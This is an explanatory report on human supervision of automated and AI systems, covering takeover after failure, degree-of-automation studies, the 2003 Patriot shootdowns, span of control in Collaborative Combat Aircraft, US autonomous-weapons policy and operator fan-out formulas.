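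### What happens at takeover

Slides published by NASA divide the poor human response to a sudden failure into three breakdowns: not noticing the problem, not understanding it, and no longer having the skill to deal with it. The slides give the example of a China Airlines Boeing 747 whose crew failed to monitor engine thrust. In February 1985, one of its engines lost power at 41,000 feet over the Pacific. The autopilot held the wings roughly level as the jet slowed, which hid how much correction it needed. When the captain disconnected the autopilot, the jet rolled over and fell some 30,000 feet before he regained control, but everyone on board survived.

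The autopilot was robust to the loss of an engine for a few minutes, and that robustness kept the crew from feeling the failure. A brittle autopilot that disconnected at once would have given them an easier problem. Automation that compensates for a fault also removes the symptoms that would have led a person to it. This mechanism is different from boredom, because even an attentive crew then has to look for the fault in the instruments.

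The broadest evidence on takeover is a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, each of which compared at least two degrees of automation (DOA). The degree rises when the machine does more of one stage of the work or takes on later stages. The stages, in order, are collecting information, interpreting it, choosing an action and carrying it out. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, summarises and defends the meta-analysis. The "lumberjack effect" is the prediction that more automation helps while it works and hurts more when it fails, as a taller tree falls harder.

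Few of the experiments had published effect sizes, so the analysts used ranks. Within each experiment, they ranked the conditions by degree of automation and by result, then computed Kendall's tau, a measure of the correlation between the two rankings. Tau is +1 if every step up in automation brings a higher score, −1 if every step up brings a lower one, and 0 if scores tend neither to rise nor to fall.

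| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

The results match the prediction on average, but individual experiments vary. Of the 11 experiments on awareness, five found less of it with more automation, four found no difference and two found more. Endsley explains the exceptions by arguing that automation at first frees people to take in information, but that this benefit disappears once other tasks compete for their attention. This matches the 1993 result. The overall effect on awareness is only just statistically significant, and tau doesn't measure how much slower or more error-prone a takeover becomes.

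The analysts separately examined six experiments in which the more automated version moved from analysing information to choosing the action. In these, the average tau was +0.68 for normal operation and −0.90 after a breakdown. They suggest that choosing their own actions keeps people aware of the situation. This is plausible and fits Endsley's 2015 advice about which parts of a job to automate. However, only two of the six experiments appear to have measured performance after a breakdown, so there is very little evidence for the −0.90 figure.

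These experiments changed how much the machine did and then made it fail, usually suddenly and completely. Their main limitation for the conundrum is that they did not widen the range of conditions the machine could handle. They therefore support the claim that more automation leads to worse takeover, but the claim that more robustness does so depends on combining them with the work on monitoring.

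### The dispute over professional operators

Most of the volunteers in those 18 experiments were students. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) therefore tested the prediction on professional operators in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator. Eight crews of three worked through operating procedures, doing every step by hand in one condition and leaving progressively more to a computer in the other three.

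Each crew went through four scenarios, one in each condition. A scenario began with a routine test of the plant's pressure relief system, which took about half an hour and opened and closed 16 valves. One relief valve stuck open, so the computer could not start its next step and the crew had to find another valve to isolate it. Later the plant suffered a disturbance and an automatic reactor shutdown, and the stuck valve mattered again.

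More automation made no reliable difference to how fast or how well the crews responded, and their measured situation awareness rose. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack effect has little to offer designers of complex systems. In an earlier exchange, they had argued that complex plants differ in kind from simple ones because their behaviour emerges from many interacting parts, and that researchers should build up principles from such settings instead of deducing them from laboratory results.

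Wickens and colleagues raise five objections in their reply. The fault was in a plant valve while the computerised procedure system kept working, and a better working aid would be expected to help with a plant fault. The awareness measure asked operators after the scenario how important different readings had been, which tests general knowledge of the plant more than knowledge of what a valve was doing at a given moment. Operators reported feeling more out of the loop with more automation. Eight crews may be too few to reveal a difference. The study also did not measure performance in normal operation, so it could not show a trade-off between that and performance during a failure.

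Endsley later accepted four of the five. She disagreed about the valve, because a plant fault that the automation cannot handle is typical of real failures. She added that crews who had seen one stuck valve would expect the next, that a checklist with no competing task is unlikely to push people out of the loop, and that a good display may have kept the crews informed.

Jamieson and Skraaning answered most of this. They had randomised the order of the conditions, and the crews did face other accumulating problems at the same time. Crews varied widely in whether they found the solution, when they applied it and how long they took, so the fault had not become routine. When they added data from two more scenarios, the differences in response time and performance were still far from significant, in an analysis with a stated 94% chance of detecting an effect. That figure depends on the effect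 size assumed, so the result makes a large effect unlikely but leaves a small one possible. They gave less weight to the operators' own reports, which might reflect dislike of an unfamiliar tool.

The two sides also disagree about what would count against the prediction. Jamieson and Skraaning treat it as a universal law, which one good counterexample would damage. Endsley treats it as a statement about probabilities, and points to a review of 26 automation-related aircraft accidents and incidents. In 58% of them, operators were out of the loop or had poor awareness. These were professional crews in real aircraft, so the problem does occur outside the laboratory. But a list of accidents leaves out the flights on which a crew noticed the fault and dealt with it, and it cannot show that the problem grows with automation.

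The nuclear study rules out the claim that more automation always makes professional crews worse in an emergency. It is weaker evidence against the conundrum, which concerns a supervisor who has had nothing to do for weeks. The crews in the study were busy with the procedure throughout, and a three-phase simulator scenario doesn't reproduce weeks of inactivity.

### Evidence from AI systems

The National Academies committee predicted in 2021 that poor understanding, poor awareness and fading manual skills would persist "even with more capable AI-based automation". Recent work gives this prediction some support, but most of it is indirect.

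The clearest result comes from medicine, in a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of four Polish clinics where doctors had begun to use AI that highlights possible growths during colonoscopies. In examinations done without the AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of 795 patients before the clinics introduced it and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards. This is the lost-skill breakdown on NASA's list, and it appeared in experienced professionals after only a few months. The study was observational, though, and the patients or the doctors' workload may have changed over the same period.

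Driving research is less consistent. In *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, Vasta and Biondi (2025) set out to combine studies of cars that steer and brake while the driver supervises. They report that some earlier studies found that drivers look away from the road much more when the automation is on, while others did not.

Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Automation and Human Oversight*, restate the conundrum as a problem for the European Union's AI Act, which requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems. They draw on 12 articles from a literature search in November 2022, more than two years before publication. They report that drivers often need about 27 seconds to recover from a side task before they can take over. Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke, in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making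 Influence Cognitive Engagement?*, argue that AI decision aids designed to support a person's analysis often replace it, making the decision-maker a passive supervisor. Their argument about design agrees with the boundary that the meta-analysis found between informing people and choosing for them.

None of these works tests the conundrum directly. A direct test would have to vary how robust an AI system is and measure how often its supervisor recovers from a failure.

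### When fewer failures make the team worse

Suppose all three steps of the argument hold. It still does not follow that a more robust machine makes the team worse, because the supervisor's failures to recover matter only when the machine fails. Let *f* be the share of missions in which the machine fails, and *c* the share of those failures from which the person recovers. The share of missions that end in an unrecovered failure is then

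*u* = *f* × (1 − *c*)

The table applies this to invented numbers for one machine before and after an upgrade.

| Invented case | *f* | *c* | Unrecovered failures in 1,000 missions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the upgrade | 0.10 | 0.8 | 20 |
| Upgrade, supervisor recovers as often as before | 0.05 | 0.8 | 10 |
| Upgrade, recovery drops to 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.6 | 20 |
| Upgrade, recovery drops to 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 25 |
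| Much larger upgrade, supervisor never recovers | 0.015 | 0 | 15 |

In the fourth row, the machine fails half as often as before and the team loses a quarter more missions. Writing 1 for the old machine and 2 for the new one, the upgrade makes the team worse when

*f*₂(1 − *c*₂) > *f*₁(1 − *c*₁)

Dividing both sides by *f*₂(1 − *c*₁) gives

(1 − *c*₂) / (1 − *c*₁) > *f*₁ / *f*₂

The left side is the factor by which the share of unrecovered failures grows, and the right side is the factor by which failures shrink. If failures fall by half, the team is worse off only if the share that goes unrecovered more than doubles. A recovery rate that starts at 0.8 would have to drop below 0.6 for that to happen.

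Teams that recover well have the most to lose if their supervisor becomes less effective. A supervisor who rescues 95% of failures misses 5%, and that share can easily double, which would cancel the benefit of halving the machine's failures. A supervisor who rescues only half of them misses 50%, which cannot more than double, so halving the failures can never make that team worse. If the new machine fails less often than the old team did (fewer than 20 times in 1,000 missions in the table), the new team does better even if its supervisor rescues no failures.

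The 1993 experiment can illustrate both outcomes, if users of each steady routine caught the average 33% of the malfunctions it missed. The more reliable steady routine missed 12.5% of malfunctions, and about 8% of all malfunctions would have gone undetected by both the routine and its users. The alternating routine missed about 28%, but its users stayed alert and only about 5% went undetected. The team with the more reliable routine would therefore have performed worse. The less reliable steady routine missed about 44%, and about 29% would have gone undetected, so the more reliable steady routine was a great improvement over it, although its users were just as inattentive.

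A fall in the recovery rate *c* also doesn't prove by itself that the supervisor has become less attentive, because robustness changes which failures remain. Suppose ten of 100 missions fail, and five of the failures are easy to rescue and five are hard. The supervisor rescues all of the easy ones and three of the hard ones, so *c* is 0.8. An upgrade then eliminates the easy failures. The supervisor, who is as alert as before, still rescues three of the five hard ones, so *c* falls to 0.6, although two missions are lost in both cases.

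Kaber describes how automating cars could become dangerous. Automation first takes over the frequent, simple hazards, so drivers get less practice. If their skill at handling moderate hazards then fades faster than engineers can automate those hazards, missed recoveries grow faster than failures shrink. To find out whether this is happening, a programme has to measure *f* and *c* for the same system in the same conditions, but test reports usually give only *f*.

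The calculation weights all unrecovered failures equally. If robust machines get harder missions, or fly with fewer people watching, each remaining failure may be more serious, and the upgrade would then have to reduce their number further to leave the team no worse off.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is a US Army missile system that defends against aircraft and ballistic missiles. Its radar tracks objects, its software classifies each one by how it moves, and the crew sees the classification as a symbol on a screen. A person has to authorise a launch in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode the system launches unless a person stops it.

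During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On the night of 22–23 March, a Patriot missile destroyed a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members, Kevin Main and David Williams. On 2 April, near Karbala, Patriot missiles brought down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Nathan White. Between the two shootdowns, an American F-16 pilot fired at a radar after his instruments warned him that it had locked on to him. The radar turned out to belong to a Patriot battery, and no one was hurt. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who reviewed the shootdowns, counted 11 engagements by US Patriot units in the main phase of the war. Nine were against ballistic missiles, and the other two were the shootdowns.

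The events began with classification errors. As the Tornado descended towards its base, the software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The British board of inquiry found that the classification criteria were too broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide instead of the threat in Iraq. In the Navy case, the system showed a ballistic missile where there was none. Hawley wrote that earlier tests had already revealed classification problems.

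A Defense Science Board task force explained in its 2005 summary why such errors mattered more in this war than designers had expected. Patriot's designers had prepared it for heavy missile attack, but in the first 30 days Iraq made nine ballistic missile attacks while the coalition flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for each attack. If the software had mislabelled just one sortie in 10,000 (an invented rate), it would have raised about four false alarms alongside nine real ones, so nearly one alarm in three would have been a friendly aircraft. The same change in the mix of conditions undermined the 99% aircraft in the earlier table.

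Several procedures that should have caught the error did not. Friendly aircraft carry a transponder that answers a coded radio challenge. The Tornado's transponder did not answer, probably because of a power fault that the aircraft's crew could not see. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, simpler challenge. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery's crew lacked the wider picture of the airspace that headquarters had. The rules of engagement allowed the battery's crew to fire in self-defence at an anti-radiation missile. The task force found that the coded challenge performed very poorly across the theatre, and that exercises had shown this for years.

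Training made it hard for Patriot crews to question the software's label. According to the British board, the Army taught crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and drilled them on generic threats with little practice at recognising false alarms. Hawley called the wider pattern "undisciplined automation", in which designers automate functions and users adopt them without working out what is left for the operator to do.

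Only the crew's engagement resembles the conundrum. The Patriot crew that fired on the Tornado had about a minute to decide. They were watching for ballistic missiles when the symbol appeared. They sent the challenge and got no reply, and a person authorised the launch. The board found that they had followed the rules, but that if they had waited, the Tornado would probably have changed course and the software would have reclassified it. The crew had no reason to doubt the symbol and no information to check it against, so watching the screen more closely would only have shown them the same false symbol sooner.

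The Navy shootdown was closer to a failure to understand the machine. After the Tornado shootdown, according to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), Patriot units kept their launchers on standby so that the system could not fire by itself. When the false ballistic missile appeared, an officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready in preparation. The battery's computer was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready. Someone who clearly understood the automation's state would have known that readying the launchers would make the system fire. In Endsley's terms, this is a failure to project what the system will do next, though even people who have been paying attention all day can be confused about a mode for a few seconds.

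The case is therefore poor evidence that *robustness* makes supervisors less attentive. The classification software was brittle, as tests had shown. Crews trusted it largely because the Army told them to, whereas in the conundrum trust grows from long experience of success. In the notation above, *f* was too high for the airspace in the shootdowns, and procedures, missing equipment and training had reduced *c* to close to zero.

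The task force recommended giving operators more involvement and control in running a battery, with new software, displays and training to make this possible. Hawley emphasized the training most. He thought an extra human approval adds little when the person giving it has only learned a drill, and he wanted crews to have enough practice on ambiguous tracks to disagree with the machine's output in the minute they have to decide.

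## Span of control: how many functions the system runs

In 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy jet because its launchers were ready while its computer was in automatic mode. Neither setting alone would have caused it to fire. The more functions a system runs, the more such combinations someone has to keep track of.

### Breadth across functions, depth within one

Span of control is how many functions the system runs, while level of autonomy is how much it does on its own within a single function. The 2015 U.S. Air Force volume gives no unit for span. A workable measure is the number of functions on a vehicle in which the software both decides and acts, whether or not a person can step in.

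Suppose an aircraft has ten functions, and software decides and acts in three of them but only gives advice in the other seven. The software's span of control is three. If an upgrade lets it act on its own advice in two more functions, the span rises to five, although the aircraft does nothing new. Engineers can therefore increase the span either by adding a function that the software runs or by giving the software more authority over an existing function until a person no longer makes the decision.

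The count also depends on how finely the list divides the functions. "Flying the aircraft" might be one entry or five (height, speed, heading, fuel and engine power), so counts for two aircraft are comparable only if they use the same list. A plain count gives the cabin lights the same weight as the weapons, so it helps to read the list as well as the total.

| | Software runs few functions | Software runs many functions |
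|---|---|---|
| **A person makes most decisions** | A guided bomb that steers to a target a person chose | The F-35's software, which merges sensor data, recognises speech and helps manage missiles and threats |
| **The machine decides and acts** | The F-16's ground collision avoidance system | An uncrewed combat aircraft that flies, navigates and runs its own sensors |

These placements are approximate because one vehicle usually has functions at several depths. They don't depend on whether anyone is on board. The U.S. Air Force volume treats remote control and autonomy as independent, and its example of full autonomy is on a piloted fighter.

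### One function, run to the full depth

Fast-jet pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented, distracted or unconscious from high g-forces. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) has one function, which is to prevent these crashes. Many times a second, it predicts the path the jet would follow if it immediately rolled to wings level and pulled up hard, and compares that path with an onboard digital map of terrain heights. It takes over and flies this recovery only when the predicted path is about to run out of clearance above the ground.

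A rough calculation gives an idea of how long it can wait. The height a diving jet loses in a recovery is about

*h* = *v* sin(*γ*) × *t* + *v*²(1 − cos *γ*) / (*g*(*n* − 1))

Here *v* is the speed, *γ* the dive angle, *t* the time needed to roll upright and build up the pull, *n* the strength of the pull in g, and *g* the acceleration of gravity. For example, a jet might be in a 30-degree dive at 200 metres a second and need one second for the roll before a 5 g pull (these values are invented but reasonable). It would lose 100 metres in the roll and about 137 in the pull-up, so an automatic recovery could start at about 240 metres, less than two and a half seconds before the jet would hit the ground.

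A system that only warned the pilot would have to activate earlier than the automatic one. If the pilot needs two seconds to react, the jet drops another 200 metres in that time, so the warning has to sound at about 440 metres. If a pilot on a practice attack plans to pull out at 350 metres, the warning sounds on every pass, and the pilot soon learns to ignore it. The automatic system doesn't activate during these passes because the pilot has always begun to recover before it needs to intervene. Not having to allow for human reaction time removes most of the nuisance activations. The automatic system also covers cases where the pilot is unconscious and can't respond to a warning.

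The engineers who built Auto GCAS ranked their requirements in the same spirit: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and only then prevent collisions. The system's main purpose comes last because pilots switch off equipment that interferes with their flying, and the system can't prevent collisions when it is off.

When a jet is two seconds from hitting a hillside, the situation can meet all of Endsley's conditions for software to act without being asked: the pilot cannot respond, there is too little time, and a collision is imminent. The software's narrow span of control also helps. Its goal is never in dispute, since no pilot wants to hit the ground, and its trigger depends on quantities that instruments can measure. It intervenes for a few seconds, then returns control to the pilot, who needs to be told almost nothing about what happened.

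The Air Force began fielding the system on F-16s in 2014, and by the early 2020s its makers credited it with saving more than ten pilots. This is unusually direct evidence for a safety device, because investigators can replay the flight data and check whether the jet would have hit the ground. Calculating a success rate would also require counting the dives in which the system acted too late or not at all. The saves are not evidence for automating other functions to the same depth. Choosing a target, for example, has no equivalent of the terrain map, and people disagree about the goal.

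### The Collaborative Combat Aircraft

The US Air Force is now buying aircraft that belong in the same row of the grid but the other column, where the software runs many functions. A Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) is an uncrewed jet that flies alongside crewed fighters such as the F-35, carries extra sensors and weapons, and takes risks that pilots would otherwise face. In June 2026 the Air Force ordered production of two types, General Atomics' FQ-42A and Anduril's FQ-44A, according to Military Times' *US Air Force awards first CCA production contracts to General Atomics, Anduril* (2026).

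The software comes in two layers. Flight autonomy keeps the aircraft in the air and is part of the airframe. Mission autonomy determines how the aircraft is used in combat. The Air Force buys mission autonomy under separate contracts, according to *US DAF awards contracts for Collaborative Combat Aircraft and software* (Singsit, 2026).

| Who does it | Typical functions |
|---|---|
| Flight autonomy | Taking off and landing, staying stable, following a route, respecting the aircraft's limits |
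| Mission autonomy | Combining sensor data, choosing manoeuvres, keeping position with other aircraft, carrying out an assigned task |
| The pilot of the crewed fighter | Assigning and changing tasks, deciding on the use of weapons |

The pilot in the bottom row also has to fly a fighter, so nearly everything above that row has to run without close attention. This is why the span is so wide.

Six companies are in a pool for the mission software: Anduril, General Atomics, Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman, RTX Collins Aerospace and Shield AI. Anduril, Collins and Shield AI are competing in the first of two six-month rounds, and the Air Force plans to name one primary supplier by summer 2027. It can license software from any company in the pool for six years. It will pay the full licence fee only for software that provides a useful combat capability.

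This arrangement depends on the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture, a set of government-owned interfaces. The architecture specifies how the two layers exchange information, so the Air Force can move mission software from one aircraft to another or replace a supplier without rebuilding the jet. In February 2026 the Air Force said it had used the architecture to integrate mission software on both prototypes. Military Times reports that the Air Force called this proof that software could move across vendors and aircraft.

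It proves that the connections work, but not that the behaviour carries over. Suppose mission software has learned to escape a missile with a turn that only one of two aircraft can make. The request for the turn arrives in the correct format on both. On the less agile jet, the flight layer limits the turn to protect the airframe, and the mission layer must be notified at once so that it can select another escape. If it keeps planning for the tighter turn, its prediction of the next ten seconds will be wrong, even though both layers have worked as designed. The Navy's boat accidents off California reportedly involved a similar breakdown.

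Each pairing of aircraft and software therefore needs its own tests. With two aircraft, six suppliers make 12 pairings, the three current competitors make six, and a single primary supplier would make two. Competition may well produce better software, but it also gives the Air Force more pairings to test.

The programme is moving quickly. The FQ-42A first flew in August 2025 and the FQ-44A in October, according to AVweb's *Air Force Awards Uncrewed Fighter Contracts*. The production decision came ten months after the FQ-42A's first flight, four months ahead of schedule. The Air Force then expected to buy more than 150 aircraft by the end of the decade and eventually about 1,000. By September 2026 it wanted at least 500 by 2032, along with 500 new drones to succeed the MQ-9, according to Trevithick's (2026) *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032*.

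These decisions about aircraft do not determine how many functions the system will run. The Air Force ordered the jets a year before it is due to choose their main software supplier, and new licences can add functions to a jet already in service. A pilot who trained with one of these aircraft in the spring may fly in the autumn with one that looks the same but runs more functions.

### Why breadth costs more than its parts

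Auto GCAS steers a jet away from the ground, and engineers can build another system that steers it away from other aircraft. Each can work perfectly by itself. But if one jet carries both, the ground system will at some point command a climb while the other commands a descent because an aircraft is just above. Engineers have to add a rule for resolving that conflict, since neither system contains one. The Air Force Research Laboratory has worked on a combined system for this reason.

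Two functions make one pair, four make six, and twelve make 66. In general, *n* functions make *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. Only some pairs affect each other, so a simple estimate of the work of designing and checking a system is

effort = *a* × *n* + *b* × *p* × *n*(*n* − 1)/2

where *a* is the effort for one function alone, *b* the effort for one interacting pair, and *p* the share of pairs that interact. Set *a* and *b* to 1 and *p* to 0.2. Four functions then take 5.2 units of effort and twelve take 25.2, so three times the functions cost nearly five times the effort. If no pairs interacted, the cost would only triple.

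So the claim that running many functions creates a greater burden than the sum of the individual functions depends on *p*. Designers have some control over *p*, for instance by giving functions separate computers or sensors. That control is limited on an aircraft, because all the functions share the same fuel and electrical power and have to be in the same place. The estimate is also optimistic because it leaves out effects that pass through three or more functions.

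The newer patrol aircraft described earlier could produce one. Its oil pressure drops, and the engine software reduces power. The flight software lets the aircraft slow down. The route software calculates that the full patrol will now take too long and cuts off the corner near the northern headland. The camera software widens its view to cover the missing stretch from farther away, which makes the picture coarser. The pilot notices the coarse picture and suspects haze. Each function responded reasonably, but the coarse picture is four steps removed from the drop in oil pressure that caused it.

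Modes make this harder. A mode is a setting in which a function follows different rules, and designers often add one to handle a new situation or a user's preference. If each function has three modes, four functions have 81 combinations and twelve have 531,441. Most of those combinations can never occur or make no difference, but a crew can't tell from the total which ones matter. The U.S. Air Force volume advises designers to add as few modes as possible, display the current mode prominently, and keep the logic consistent across functions. Consistency may be the most useful of these on a machine with a wide span, because a pilot who understands one function can make a fair guess about the others.

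An accident at Nagoya in 1994 involved all of these factors. As the crew of a China Airlines Airbus A300 was trying to land, the first officer accidentally triggered go-around mode, which makes the aircraft climb away from the runway. The crew then engaged the autopilot in that mode. The first officer pushed the nose down with the elevators, the hinged surfaces on the tail, and the autopilot countered by slowly tilting the whole horizontal tail to bring the nose up. For a while the two inputs roughly cancelled, so the flight path showed little sign of the conflict. When engine power increased, the nose rose steeply and the aircraft stalled. The crash killed 264 of the 271 people on board.

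The airliner had an ordinary autopilot with a modest span of control by the standards of a CCA, but two surfaces that control the same thing were enough to let the pilot and autopilot work against each other. Endsley used nearly the reverse case, in which a pilot wants to go around while the software tries to land, to explain why crew and machine need to share their current goals.

### Does a wider span need more communication?

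Endsley claimed that the wider the span of control, the more the crew needs to be told about what the software has done. The oil-pressure example suggests that this need comes from interactions between functions, because the pilot has to know how one function's action has affected the others. Twelve functions that don't affect each other could report separately, and the pilot could ignore most of them.

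The interface has to select what to report because it can't report everything. The U.S. Air Force volume lists 11 kinds of information that a person and an autonomous system should share, including the validity of the data, the status of each task, the effect of each side's work on the other's, and the expected actions of each. For a machine with 12 functions, that comes to as many as 132 items, all of which may change in flight. The same volume warns against software that directs people's attention to part of the information unless it is highly reliable, because people struggle to make up for what a poor selection leaves out. A wide span of control therefore tends to add another function, deciding what the pilot sees, which has to be among the most dependable on the aircraft.

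*Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp, Chen and colleagues, 2016) tested how explanations from a planning agent affect the people using it. Volunteers directed a mixed group of uncrewed vehicles. For each mission the agent offered two plans and recommended one, sometimes wrongly. The display showed basic information about the plans, that information plus the agent's reasoning, or all of that plus the agent's uncertainty. Volunteers chose better and trusted the agent more when the display included more of this information, and neither their workload nor their response time rose.

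More explanation does not always help, though. In *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (2017), Wright, Chen and colleagues had volunteers guide a convoy while an agent suggested route changes. When the agent gave its reasons, volunteers were less likely to accept a bad suggestion without checking it. When the display also showed how old the agent's information was, they became more complacent again and did worse. The information's age is useful in principle, but volunteers had no clear way to tell what it meant for their decision.

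Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022) reviewed 17 experiments in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*. They found that transparency had a promising overall effect on situation awareness and performance, without adding workload, when people judged an agent's proposals or supervised its work. Results varied with the task, the type of agent and how well designers had integrated the transparency information into the main display.

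None of this tests Endsley's claim about span directly. The two planning experiments involved several vehicles but essentially one function, choosing a plan or a route, and they varied how fully the agent explained it. The agent also waited for an answer, whereas software with a wide span has often already acted in several functions at once, and the pilot has to work out what it did. The encouraging finding on workload may not hold for such software, because reading one explanation at a time takes a volunteer little effort, but six that arrive together compete for the same person's attention. A proper test would keep the level of autonomy fixed, vary the number of functions and how strongly they interact, and measure how quickly people trace a symptom to its cause.

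The claim is plausible for now, and there is a good case for explaining reasons. There is much less support for the idea that a better display can make any span of control manageable.

### How US weapons policy limits span

Both engineering and policy limit span. Directive 3000.09, the main US policy on autonomous weapons, covers particular functions and leaves most others to the designers. Its current published text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sets policy for "autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapon systems". Scharre (2023), who led the working group behind the original directive, describes this version as the first major update since 2012.

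The functions that matter are selecting and engaging targets. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) sorts weapons into three categories by the human role in these functions, not by how advanced the technology is. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets or groups of targets that an operator has selected. A human-supervised autonomous weapon allows an operator to watch the engagement and halt it. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. A missile that guides itself over a long distance to a target a person picked is therefore semi-autonomous.

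Like the 2012 version, the directive requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not ban lethal autonomous weapons or require a human in the loop for every strike, though many people believe it requires the latter. The Congressional Research Service explains that judgment here means a broad human decision about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and does not require manual control. A US government paper of 2018 added that the appropriate level can differ "even across different functions in a weapon system". In the terms used here, the policy allows each function its own depth.

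Software can fly an armed CCA, choose its route and run its radar without changing the aircraft's category under the directive, but letting it select targets would change the category. The Air Force calls the CCA "semi-autonomous". In the directive that term has the exact meaning given above, but in a press release it may just mean that a person is involved somewhere. The directive does not cover unarmed CCAs, so two identical airframes with the same span can come under different rules.

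Weapon systems that the directive covers also need thorough testing against opponents who adapt. They must complete an engagement within the time and area that the commander intended, or else break it off or ask the operator. A secondary review adds approval by three senior officials before development and three before fielding, though the deputy secretary can waive it for urgent military need. If the way a system operates changes, for example through machine learning, it needs further tests. These tests could slow the replacement of software that the Air Force hopes to update quickly. The reference architecture may cut the time needed to install a new version, but it does not shorten the tests of how that version handles a weapon.

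The current version of the directive may soon be replaced. On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum on military and intelligence uses of AI, which Crowell's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) says could signal a major change in autonomous weapons policy. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary of War 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. No new text was publicly known by early October, and a late-September account of the UN weapons talks, Fakti.bg's *US, Russia soften global rules on AI weapons*, still describes the 2023 version as the US rule. An unpublished revision is possible, though the law requires the Pentagon to notify Congress's defence committees of any change within 30 days.

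Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports on a targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April but did not publish. The doctrine describes current practice as a human starting each action and anticipates systems in which AI starts actions while a human monitors, which would move parts of targeting to supervisory control. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, a stronger commitment than anything the 2023 directive requires. At the UN talks, according to Washington Post reporting relayed by Fakti.bg, US and Russian diplomats removed a provision from a draft agreement for a person to check certain AI-identified targets before a strike.

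The strength of a limit on one function also depends on how clearly definitions separate it from the functions next to it. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means, and favours updating the existing definitions. Under the 2023 text, a system is still semi-autonomous if software finds objects in the sensor data, identifies them, ranks them and recommends a weapon, as long as an operator makes the selection. The system can therefore run the functions leading up to selection, and the operator sees only what those functions pass on.

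*'A moral red line'?*, by Rabechault and Zamora, quotes an expert who says American forces struck as many as 1,000 targets a day in this year's war with Iran. At that rate, they struck one every 86 seconds on average. Many people share such work, so the average does not show how much time was spent on each target. But the pace explains why another of their experts, Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, asks what kind of supervision would ensure that an operator is exercising judgment and not just rubber-stamping the machine's recommendations.

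## How many vehicles one person can supervise

Fan-out, the number of vehicles one person can supervise effectively, depends on how often each vehicle needs help and how long the help takes. A claim that one person controls a hundred drones leaves out how much attention each drone gets.

Armed forces want a high fan-out (many vehicles per operator) mainly so that they need fewer operators. Nehme and Cummings (2007), in *An Analysis of Heterogeneity in Futuristic Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, noted that each uncrewed vehicle at the time needed several operators and that the Predator fleet did not have enough of them. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, reported that one person had managed from one to 12 aircraft in earlier simulations. Such a wide range is of little use to planners unless they know what determines how many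 aircraft one person can manage.

### Deriving the formula

In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003), Olsen and Goodrich proposed measuring a robot's autonomy by its neglect time (NT), which is how long a person can ignore the robot before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time (IT) is how long the person then needs to bring performance back up.

A supervised vehicle alternates between the two, so a full cycle lasts NT + IT. In each cycle the person spends IT on that vehicle and has NT to spare. Every further vehicle needs an IT of its own, so NT/IT more vehicles fit into the spare time. Adding the first vehicle gives

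FO = NT/IT + 1

If a patrol aircraft flies well for 600 seconds without attention (the neglect time) and then needs 60 seconds of its pilot's time (the interaction time), the fan-out is 600/60 + 1, or 11 aircraft. The pilot attends to each in turn and returns to the first after 660 seconds, just as its neglect time runs out. Doubling the neglect time or halving the interaction time would raise the fan-out to 21, so improving the interface can increase it as much as improving the aircraft.

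Neglect time depends on what counts as acceptable performance. If a commander lets a patrol drift farther off its line, the same aircraft might go 900 seconds without help, which would raise the fan-out to 16. Neglect time, like a failure rate, also holds only for particular conditions, so a fan-out figure needs both a performance standard and a list of conditions.

The "+ 1" has a condition of its own. In 2004, Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, used a slightly different formula, which divides a robot's activity time by its interaction time. Activity time is how long the robot makes useful progress after a command, whether or not anyone is watching. A car is moving almost all the time its driver steers it, but a factory robot does nothing while a technician sets it up. If *O* is the share of the interaction during which the vehicle keeps working, their version becomes

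FO = NT/IT + *O*

The usual formula assumes that *O* is 1. *O* is closer to 0 for an aircraft that circles uselessly while its pilot plans a new route, so the pilot keeps 10 aircraft at work instead of 11.

### What the formula assumes

The formula treats the vehicles as identical and independent. Nehme and Cummings add that it assumes requests for help arrive one at a time, the person answers each immediately, and the person never attends to the wrong vehicle or sits idle while one needs attention.

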